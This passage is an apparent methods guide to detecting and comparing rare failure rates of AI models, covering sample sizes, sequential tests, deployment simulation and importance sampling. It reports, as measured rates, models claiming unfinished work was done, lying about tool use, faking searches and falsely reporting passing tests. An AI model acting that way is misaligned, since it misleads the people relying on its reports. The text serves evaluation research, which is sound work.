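Comparing five levels of reasoning effort with one another takes ten tests. If all five had the same failure rate and each test used the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 29%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by ten, as it did for the ten pairs of Claude models, which lowers it to 0.5%. The 1.96 in the sample-size formula then becomes 2.81, and the 7.85 becomes 13.3, so each setting needs about 1.7 times as many sessions.

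Shares of 1% and 2% then require about 3,900 sessions per setting, or nearly 20,000 for all five. If the evaluator only compares each of the four new settings with the current one, the factor drops to about 1.4. Deciding before the study which comparisons matter therefore saves sessions.

Holm's method is a better default than plain Bonferroni. With ten p-values, it compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. It gives the same protection against false alarms and never finds fewer differences. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) uses it to compare ways of intervening when an agent seems likely to fail, and also reports the smallest effect each comparison could detect. That limit is useful to know because results could vary widely between runs. One intervention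 had a success rate of 26.7% with one random seed and 3.3% with another. The paper corrects separately for each combination of model and benchmark, which makes a false alarm somewhere in the study more likely than if it corrected for all the comparisons together.

The same problem arises when an evaluator compares two settings on many kinds of failure. Ten failure types require ten tests, so the evaluator should either correct for the number of tests or name one failure type as the main outcome.

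### Stopping when the result looks significant

Checking the p-value as results come in and stopping once it falls below 0.05 can save sessions, but each check is another chance for a false alarm. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, recount McPherson's demonstration, from clinical trials, that ten checks at the usual threshold raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to nearly 20%. Checking after every observation is worse still. Miller (2010), in *How Not To Run an A/B Test*, gives an example in which doing so for up to 150 observations produces false alarms 26.1% of the time.

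Sequential tests allow early stopping without this problem. The simplest kind sets a stricter threshold for every check. McPherson calculated that using a 1.07% threshold at each of ten planned checks keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. A study that runs to the end then needs about 30% more sessions to keep 80% power.

Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, applied this approach to 206 models that process images and text. Stopping once a score was known to within 2.5 percentage points saved 80% of the cost of running the full set of benchmarks. That precision is fine for a score of 60% but too coarse for a failure rate of 1%. Their method also assumes that the test statistic is roughly normal at each check, which isn't true when the first few hundred sessions contain only one or two failures.

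A method from website testing suits rare failures better because it uses only the number of events. In *Simple Sequential A/B Testing*, Miller (2015) advises choosing a maximum total number of events, N, in advance. The experimenter then assigns users at random and stops if one version leads the other by 2.25√N events. If the total reaches N first, the experimenter stops and declares no winner.

With N = 79, an evaluator would stop when one setting has 20 more affected sessions than the other. If one setting's true share is double the other's, this happens about 83% of the time, and the study ends after 57 affected sessions on average, compared with about 74 for a fixed design with similar power. At shares of 0.1% and 0.2%, that means about 19,000 sessions per setting instead of roughly 24,500. But if both shares are 0.1%, the study will almost always continue to 79 affected sessions, which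 takes about 39,500 sessions per setting. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of more efficient evaluation methods, also notes that sequential testing saves least when two models are close.

The evaluator must count affected sessions, not individual events, because the method assumes that events are independent. If events were counted in the shared example, the session with 28 false reports would by itself have put B far enough ahead to stop the study and declare a difference.

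### Planning a comparison

A pilot study gives the first estimates of the failure rate and of k. *Non-specific effects of rabies vaccine on the incidence of common infectious disease* describes a medical pilot study that followed 90 students for seven weeks. The researchers used it to estimate the number of illnesses and a k of 0.4, and calculated that they needed 215 people per group to detect a 25% reduction. They also planned an internal pilot, using data from the first 300 participants to check the original assumptions while the trial was running.

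Rare failures are much harder to plan for. Suppose a pilot of 200 sessions finds two affected ones. The estimated share is 1%, but the 95% interval runs from 0.12% to 3.6%. Detecting a doubling would take about 20,000 sessions per setting at the low end of that interval and about 600 at the high end. One solution is to fix the number of affected sessions instead of the total number of sessions. The evaluator alternates between the settings until the two together have 74 affected sessions.

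An evaluator who counts events also needs a cautious value of k. With setting A's estimate of zero, the evaluator would plan 163 sessions per setting to detect a rise from 0.15 to 0.30 events per session. If k were really 17, that study would have only about a 27% chance of detecting the rise, and it would have needed about 720 sessions per setting. It is safer to use the upper end of the interval for k, or a value from a large set of earlier sessions with a similar agent. If neither is available, the evaluator can calculate the sample size for several values of k and make the affected share the main outcome.

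The next step is to choose the smallest difference that would matter, which should depend on its consequences, because the number of sessions needed rises steeply as the difference shrinks. Detecting a rise from 1% to 1.1% takes about 163,000 sessions per setting, more than many companies will run before they replace the model. A doubling to 2% might be enough to change which setting a company uses, and detecting it takes about 2,300 sessions per setting.

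The evaluator then calculates the sample size and adjusts it for repeated tasks, multiple comparisons and any planned early checks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends adding a margin because the pilot's estimates are uncertain. If the required sample exceeds the budget, the evaluator can design the study to detect only a larger difference, measure a more common failure that tends to accompany the rare one, or run the study knowing that it may be inconclusive.

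When a study is too small, the right conclusion is usually "not distinguishable". Suppose an evaluator runs 200 sessions per setting and finds 2 affected sessions under A and 5 under B. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.45. The report should give both counts, the ratio of 2.5 with its interval of roughly 0.5 to 13, and the smallest difference the study could reliably detect, in this case a rise from 1% to about 6%. Kaur asks evaluators to set that smallest difference in advance so they cannot choose it to suit the result.

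Two settings may have different failure rates even when the data can't distinguish them. To show that B's share is less than double A's, the evaluator needs an interval for the ratio of B's share to A's that lies entirely below 2. If both true shares are 1%, the evaluator needs about 3,300 sessions per setting for an 80% chance of getting such an interval.

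## What very large samples and targeted sampling have shown

Telling a failure rate of 0.01% from one of 0.02% takes about 235,000 sessions per setting, which is more than most evaluators can run. OpenAI has reached samples of about that size by testing one reply per conversation instead of whole sessions. Other researchers have tried to use fewer, either by testing where failures are most likely and correcting for that selection afterward, or by extrapolating from small tests.

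### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Williams and colleagues wanted to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. A judge checked these replies for 20 kinds of failure, and after the release the same judge checked the new model's real replies. The study used roughly 1.3 million real conversations, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of three earlier models.

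Because it tests only one reply per conversation, the method cannot reveal an extreme session like the one in setting B.

Even 200,000 conversations are too few to detect a doubling in the rate of the rarest failures. Detecting a doubling takes about 25 failures at the lower rate, or about 12 per 100,000 conversations in a sample of this size. Seven of the 20 kinds of failure were rarer than that under GPT-5.2.

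The researchers also preregistered a prediction (recorded it publicly in advance) that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misbehavior at a frequency of 0.00286% or more, about 1 in 35,000. They assumed that their audit would detect any new kind appearing at least ten times. A failure at that frequency would appear 20 times on average in 700,000 conversations, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They allowed for up to ten new kinds, which put the total risk of missing one at 5%. The audit found no new kinds. If it could have detected a failure from a single occurrence, the rule of three would have given a limit about one-seventh as high.

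### How good the forecasts were

The most useful forecast for a release decision is often whether a failure will become more or less common. Nine kinds of disallowed content, such as hate and extremism, tracked across three releases gave 27 cases. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13, and an older test that used prompts known to cause trouble did so in 7. Across all tracked categories, including those the older test did not cover, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time.

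The evidence that the simulation beats the older test is weaker than the 12-to-7 score suggests. The two disagreed in only five cases, all in the simulation's favor, and McNemar's test on those cases gives p = 0.063. Three of the five concerned extremism, where the older test produced no failures from any model and so could not predict a change.

Forecasting the rate itself is harder. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 turns.

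| Failure | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming to have completed work that was not done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Williams and colleagues measured forecast error mainly as a ratio, so forecasts of half and twice the true rate are both off by a factor of 2. Because a zero count would make this ratio zero or undefined, they replaced K failures in N conversations with (K + ½)/(N + 1), the mean of the posterior behind the Jeffreys interval. Zero failures in 200,000 conversations then becomes 0.25 per 100,000, and one failure becomes 0.75. Since a single failure can triple the smoothed rate, ratios between the very lowest rates mean little.

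For the preregistered tests they used a likelihood score. If the forecast is p and the judge finds K failures in N conversations, the score is

−[K·ln p + (N − K)·ln(1 − p)] / N

A lower score means the forecast made the observed count less surprising. An error by a given factor raises the score more when the failure is common, so being wrong by a factor of 2 counts 100 times as much at 200 per 100,000 as at 2 per 100,000.

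A few common failures can therefore determine the average score, much as one session can determine a pooled rate. On average, the simulation did slightly worse than assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue. It would have done better than that baseline if fabricated facts, where its error was large, had been excluded. Without its success in predicting lies about tools, it would have done much worse.

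The test against the older prompts first gave a p-value of 0.006. The researchers then found and corrected a mistake that had made the older prompts look worse, and the p-value rose to the 0.047 mentioned earlier. Because they made the correction after seeing the data, they do not treat the result as confirmatory.

### Bias in a large sample

The largest error concerned calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Chance cannot explain this gap, because at the real rate 100,000 simulated replies would contain about 35 cases and almost never as few as two.

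To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any difference from the real rates had to come from the test environment. This difference explained most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was that the tests and ChatGPT used different software to generate replies. A larger sample would have reduced the random error in the measured rate but would not have corrected this problem.

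Comparing two settings in the same environment can remove some of this bias. For harassment, the simulation forecast rates of 34.2 per 100,000 for GPT-5.1 and 29.2 for GPT-5.2, while the real rates were 70.4 and 56.0. Both forecasts were about half the real rate, but the ratio between them was nearly right. The bias does not cancel if the environment affects one setting more than the other. For example, a faulty browser tool would distort the comparison if only one setting tended to misuse it.

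Rates also changed over time. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models, though system prompt updates may explain part of this. This is another reason to measure both settings over the same period.

Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on files and services that may have changed since the original session. Williams and colleagues took about 120,000 internal coding sessions and had a language model simulate the tools' responses. They then showed another model a real and a simulated continuation and asked it to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time at first. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulating model had access to the original session, a matching copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services.

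### The same method with public data

Few evaluators have access to private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), Sheahan and Carroll repeated the simulation with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. They tested five OpenAI models on 19 kinds of failure and compared the results with real usage. One failure in a sample of this size is a rate of about 0.001%.

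Ninety-five percent of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but far too coarse to detect a doubling of the rate. In a similar test, Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better, and were right 63.9% of the time.

The forecasts' errors were about 37 times as large for six kinds of failure linked to agents as for the others. These six include lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work, which are the closest matches to a false report that tests passed. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, so they contain little that resembles a long coding session.

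### Importance sampling

A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the situations where failures are likely and correcting for the resulting bias. The standard technique for this is importance sampling.

Let P(z) be the probability of task z in normal use. The evaluator:

1. chooses a different distribution, Q(z), that selects failure-prone tasks more often;
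2. draws N tasks from Q and runs a session on each, recording fᵢ = 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise;
3. gives each session the weight wᵢ = P(zᵢ)/Q(zᵢ);
4. estimates the failure rate as (1/N) Σ wᵢfᵢ.

If Q selects a task ten times too often, that task gets a weight of one tenth, which cancels the oversampling. The estimate is therefore unbiased, as long as Q can select every task that can fail.

For example, suppose the test command is broken in 1% of a coding agent's sessions. The agent makes a false report in 10% of those sessions and in 0.01% of the others, so about 0.11% of all sessions contain a false report. An evaluator who runs 1,000 ordinary sessions can expect about one with a false report.

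Suppose the evaluator draws half of the 1,000 tasks from those with a broken command. About 50 of these 500 sessions will be affected, each with a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The other 500 sessions each have a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, but usually none of them is affected. The estimate is then 50 × 0.02/1,000, or 0.1%. On average, this design is about as precise as 5,000 ordinary sessions.

Concentrating the test further on the broken commands would not help. They cause 91% of the failures, but if they also made up 91% of the test, the advantage over ordinary sampling would disappear, because failures on other tasks would be rare in the test and each would carry a weight of 11.

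### Finding failure-prone inputs

Evaluators usually do not know in advance which tasks a model is likely to fail. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used the cross-entropy method to find these tasks. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on school mathematics problems built from nine templates. A program can change the names and numbers in each template, giving about 100,000 versions of it.

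Failures were concentrated on a few values. On a problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when one of the fractions was 2/7. The cross-entropy method finds such values step by step:

1. It draws versions of the problem with every value equally likely, and keeps those the model gets wrong.
2. For each blank in the template, it calculates the share of failures with each value, using the importance weights.
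3. It moves the sampling probabilities a tenth of the way toward those shares.
4. It draws again from the new probabilities, and repeats the process for ten rounds.

Kim and colleagues then drew 10% to 50% of the final sample from the original distribution. This precaution, called defensive sampling, limits how large a weight can become. If 10% of the sample comes from the original distribution, no weight can exceed 10.

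Targeted sampling helped most for Gemini on one template, where ordinary sampling needed 156 times as many problems for the same precision. In most cases, ordinary sampling needed between 1 and 17 times as many. The researchers counted a problem as failed only if most of the model's answers to it were wrong, and the 156-fold difference came with 16 answers per problem. With four answers, the difference on the same template almost disappeared. Majority voting removes occasional errors and leaves recurring ones, which are easier to target. An evaluator who wants to know how often a single session fails has to count the occasional errors too, so targeted sampling will probably help less.

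The method distinguished models that look the same on an ordinary benchmark. On one template, all three models were more than 99.9% accurate, but their failure rates were 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.033% for Gemini and 0.061% for Qwen. Ordinary sampling would need about 53,000 problems per model to separate the highest rate from the lowest, and over 800,000 to separate the two lowest, based on the sample-size formula for comparing two proportions.

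### Rare outputs from a fixed prompt

A model may fail only once in thousands of attempts at the same prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests and sampled 10,000 answers to each request from each model. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both complied with 1.6% of the requests when they gave only their most likely answer. Across the 10,000 answers to each request, Llama complied at least once with 74.0% of the requests and Qwen with 63.9%.

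To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, the researchers used activation steering, which alters a model's internal activity, to make harmful answers more likely. They sampled from the altered model and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. With 10 to 20 times fewer samples, the results generally matched those from ordinary sampling. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000.

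Small changes in wording had very large effects. Qwen's estimated probability of a harmful answer to one request rose from 0.02% to 45% after a non-adversarial rephrasing by another model. For a different request, Phi-4's rose from 5 in a trillion to 0.15%. Ten thousand ordinary samples are too few to check a figure as low as 5 in a trillion, but they are enough to check many of the larger shifts. Comparing two settings on only one wording of each request may therefore give a precise result that does not hold for other wordings.

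### Checks against known probabilities

Estimates of very small probabilities are hard to verify because the true values are unknown. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) used events whose frequency earlier researchers had measured with 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. Each event was simply a tiny model, with one, two or four layers, predicting a particular next token (a word or part of one). The probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. For an event with a probability of 1 in a billion, 4.3 billion inputs contain only about four examples.

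Importance sampling over inputs often found no example of the rarest events and gave an estimate of zero. Another method, which recombines parts of the model's internal activity, tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method was less biased, but its errors varied more from one event to another. It did best or tied for best under scores that treat overestimates and underestimates about equally, but the method that overestimates did better under scores that penalize underestimates heavily. Overestimating may be acceptable when setting a safety limit, but in a comparison of two settings it could hide a difference or create a false one.

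*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) also used events with known probabilities. The researchers retrained a copy of the model to produce the event more often, sampled from the copy and reweighted the results. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, this was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. But the models were small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. With 128 samples from the smaller model, estimates for these events were typically within a factor of 16 of the true probability in 95% of repeated runs. That is good accuracy for events so rare, but not enough to distinguish two settings whose rates differ tenfold.

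*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still at an early stage. When Yang and colleagues tested that paper's approach, which explores outputs by changing them a little at a time, they found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

### Forecasting by extrapolation

Jones, Tong and colleagues extrapolated from small tests to larger deployments in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). Each request has its own probability of causing a failure, and the highest of these probabilities is likely to be larger when users send more requests. They found that −ln(−ln p), where p is the highest probability among n requests, rises roughly in a straight line with ln n. They fitted the line to the ten riskiest requests in the test and extended it to larger values of n.

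In practice, each tenfold increase in requests multiplies −ln p by a constant, where p is the failure probability of the worst request. Suppose p is 0.01% for the worst request in 100 and 0.1% for the worst in 1,000. −ln p then falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. Applying the same factor again gives a p of 0.56% for the worst request in 10,000, and applying it once more gives 2.1% for the worst in 100,000.

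Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. They usually measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which can be calculated directly from the model without sampling. Agent sessions have no such shortcut, so measuring each probability would take many runs.

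They also used forecasts to choose between two models for generating attacks on a fixed budget, which is close to comparing two settings. Choosing by forecast was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more frequent winner. Accuracy rose to 79% when the true risks differed by more than a factor of 100. The researchers never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and they assumed that users would send the same kinds of requests as in the test. Each line is based on only ten requests, so a few unusual ones can change the forecast considerably.

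### When a few weights dominate

Importance sampling can recreate the problem of the extreme session. In the example with broken test commands, there is about a 5% chance that one of the 500 sessions without a broken command fails. That failure would have a weight of 1.98, as much as 99 failures with a broken command, and would raise the estimate from 0.1% to 0.3%.

The effective sample size measures this concentration. For the failures in a sample, it is

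(Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

Fifty failures with equal weights have an effective size of 50. Adding the failure with a weight of 1.98 reduces the effective size to 2.3. If we use the false-report counts from setting B's three affected sessions as weights, the formula gives an effective size of 30²/(1² + 1² + 28²), or 1.15.

A high effective sample size can be misleading because it describes only the failures that occurred. Suppose the agent made false reports in 0.05% of ordinary tasks instead of 0.01%, so that the true affected share was 0.15%. In 78% of studies, none of the 500 ordinary sessions would be affected. The evaluator would typically report a rate of 0.1% with an interval from 0.07% to 0.13%, and nothing in the data would show that the estimate was too low. Yang and colleagues give the same warning about rare outputs, since the paths to failure that the altered model rarely follows have the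 largest weights but seldom appear in the sample.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, encountered this when they tested Angell and colleagues' method on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They averaged five runs of 1,024 samples each. The last column gives the typical error expected from the same number of ordinary samples.

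| Harmful request | Rate in 10,000 ordinary samples | Error, Angell and colleagues' method | Error, Liu and colleagues' method | Typical error, ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 31% | 14% | 9% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 44% | 16% | 7% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 129% | 26% | 28% |

For illegal goods, Angell and colleagues' method had an effective sample size of 1.00, so a single answer almost entirely determined the estimate. The setup may partly explain this, because the altered model gave harmful answers less often than the original in the other two categories. These failures are also common enough for ordinary sampling to work well.

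Liu and colleagues' method samples only from the original model. Partway through generating the answers, it copies those that seem likely to end in a failure and drops some of the others. It then adjusts the weights to account for these changes. On a failure that occurs about once in 80,000 outputs, the best version of the method was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling.

### Long agent sessions

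Most of these demonstrations used single answers or short texts. Reweighting is much harder for long sessions, because the weight of an output is the product of one probability ratio per token. Suppose the logarithm of each ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. The variation in the weights then reduces the effective sample size by a factor of about 2.7 for outputs of 100 tokens and about 22,000 for outputs of 1,000 tokens. Agent sessions can be far longer than 1,000 tokens.

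Angell and colleagues reduce the problem by having the altered model write only the beginning of an answer and the original model write the rest, so the later ratios all equal 1. They also give a formula for multi-turn conversations, but they tested only single replies from models that do not reason before answering. Their method also requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators of commercial models rarely have.

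Choosing failure-prone tasks, as Kim and colleagues did, is more promising for agents. The weight then depends only on the task, so it does not grow with session length. The evaluator also needs no access to the model's internals. To compare two settings, an evaluator could search for failure-prone tasks under each, combine the two lists with a share of ordinary tasks, and run the same mixture under both. Searching under only one setting could miss tasks on which the other fails.

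None of these studies used targeted sampling on long agent sessions, and it would help only if failures depend on the task. If a session like the one with 28 false reports can begin by chance on any task, choosing particular tasks will not make one appear sooner.
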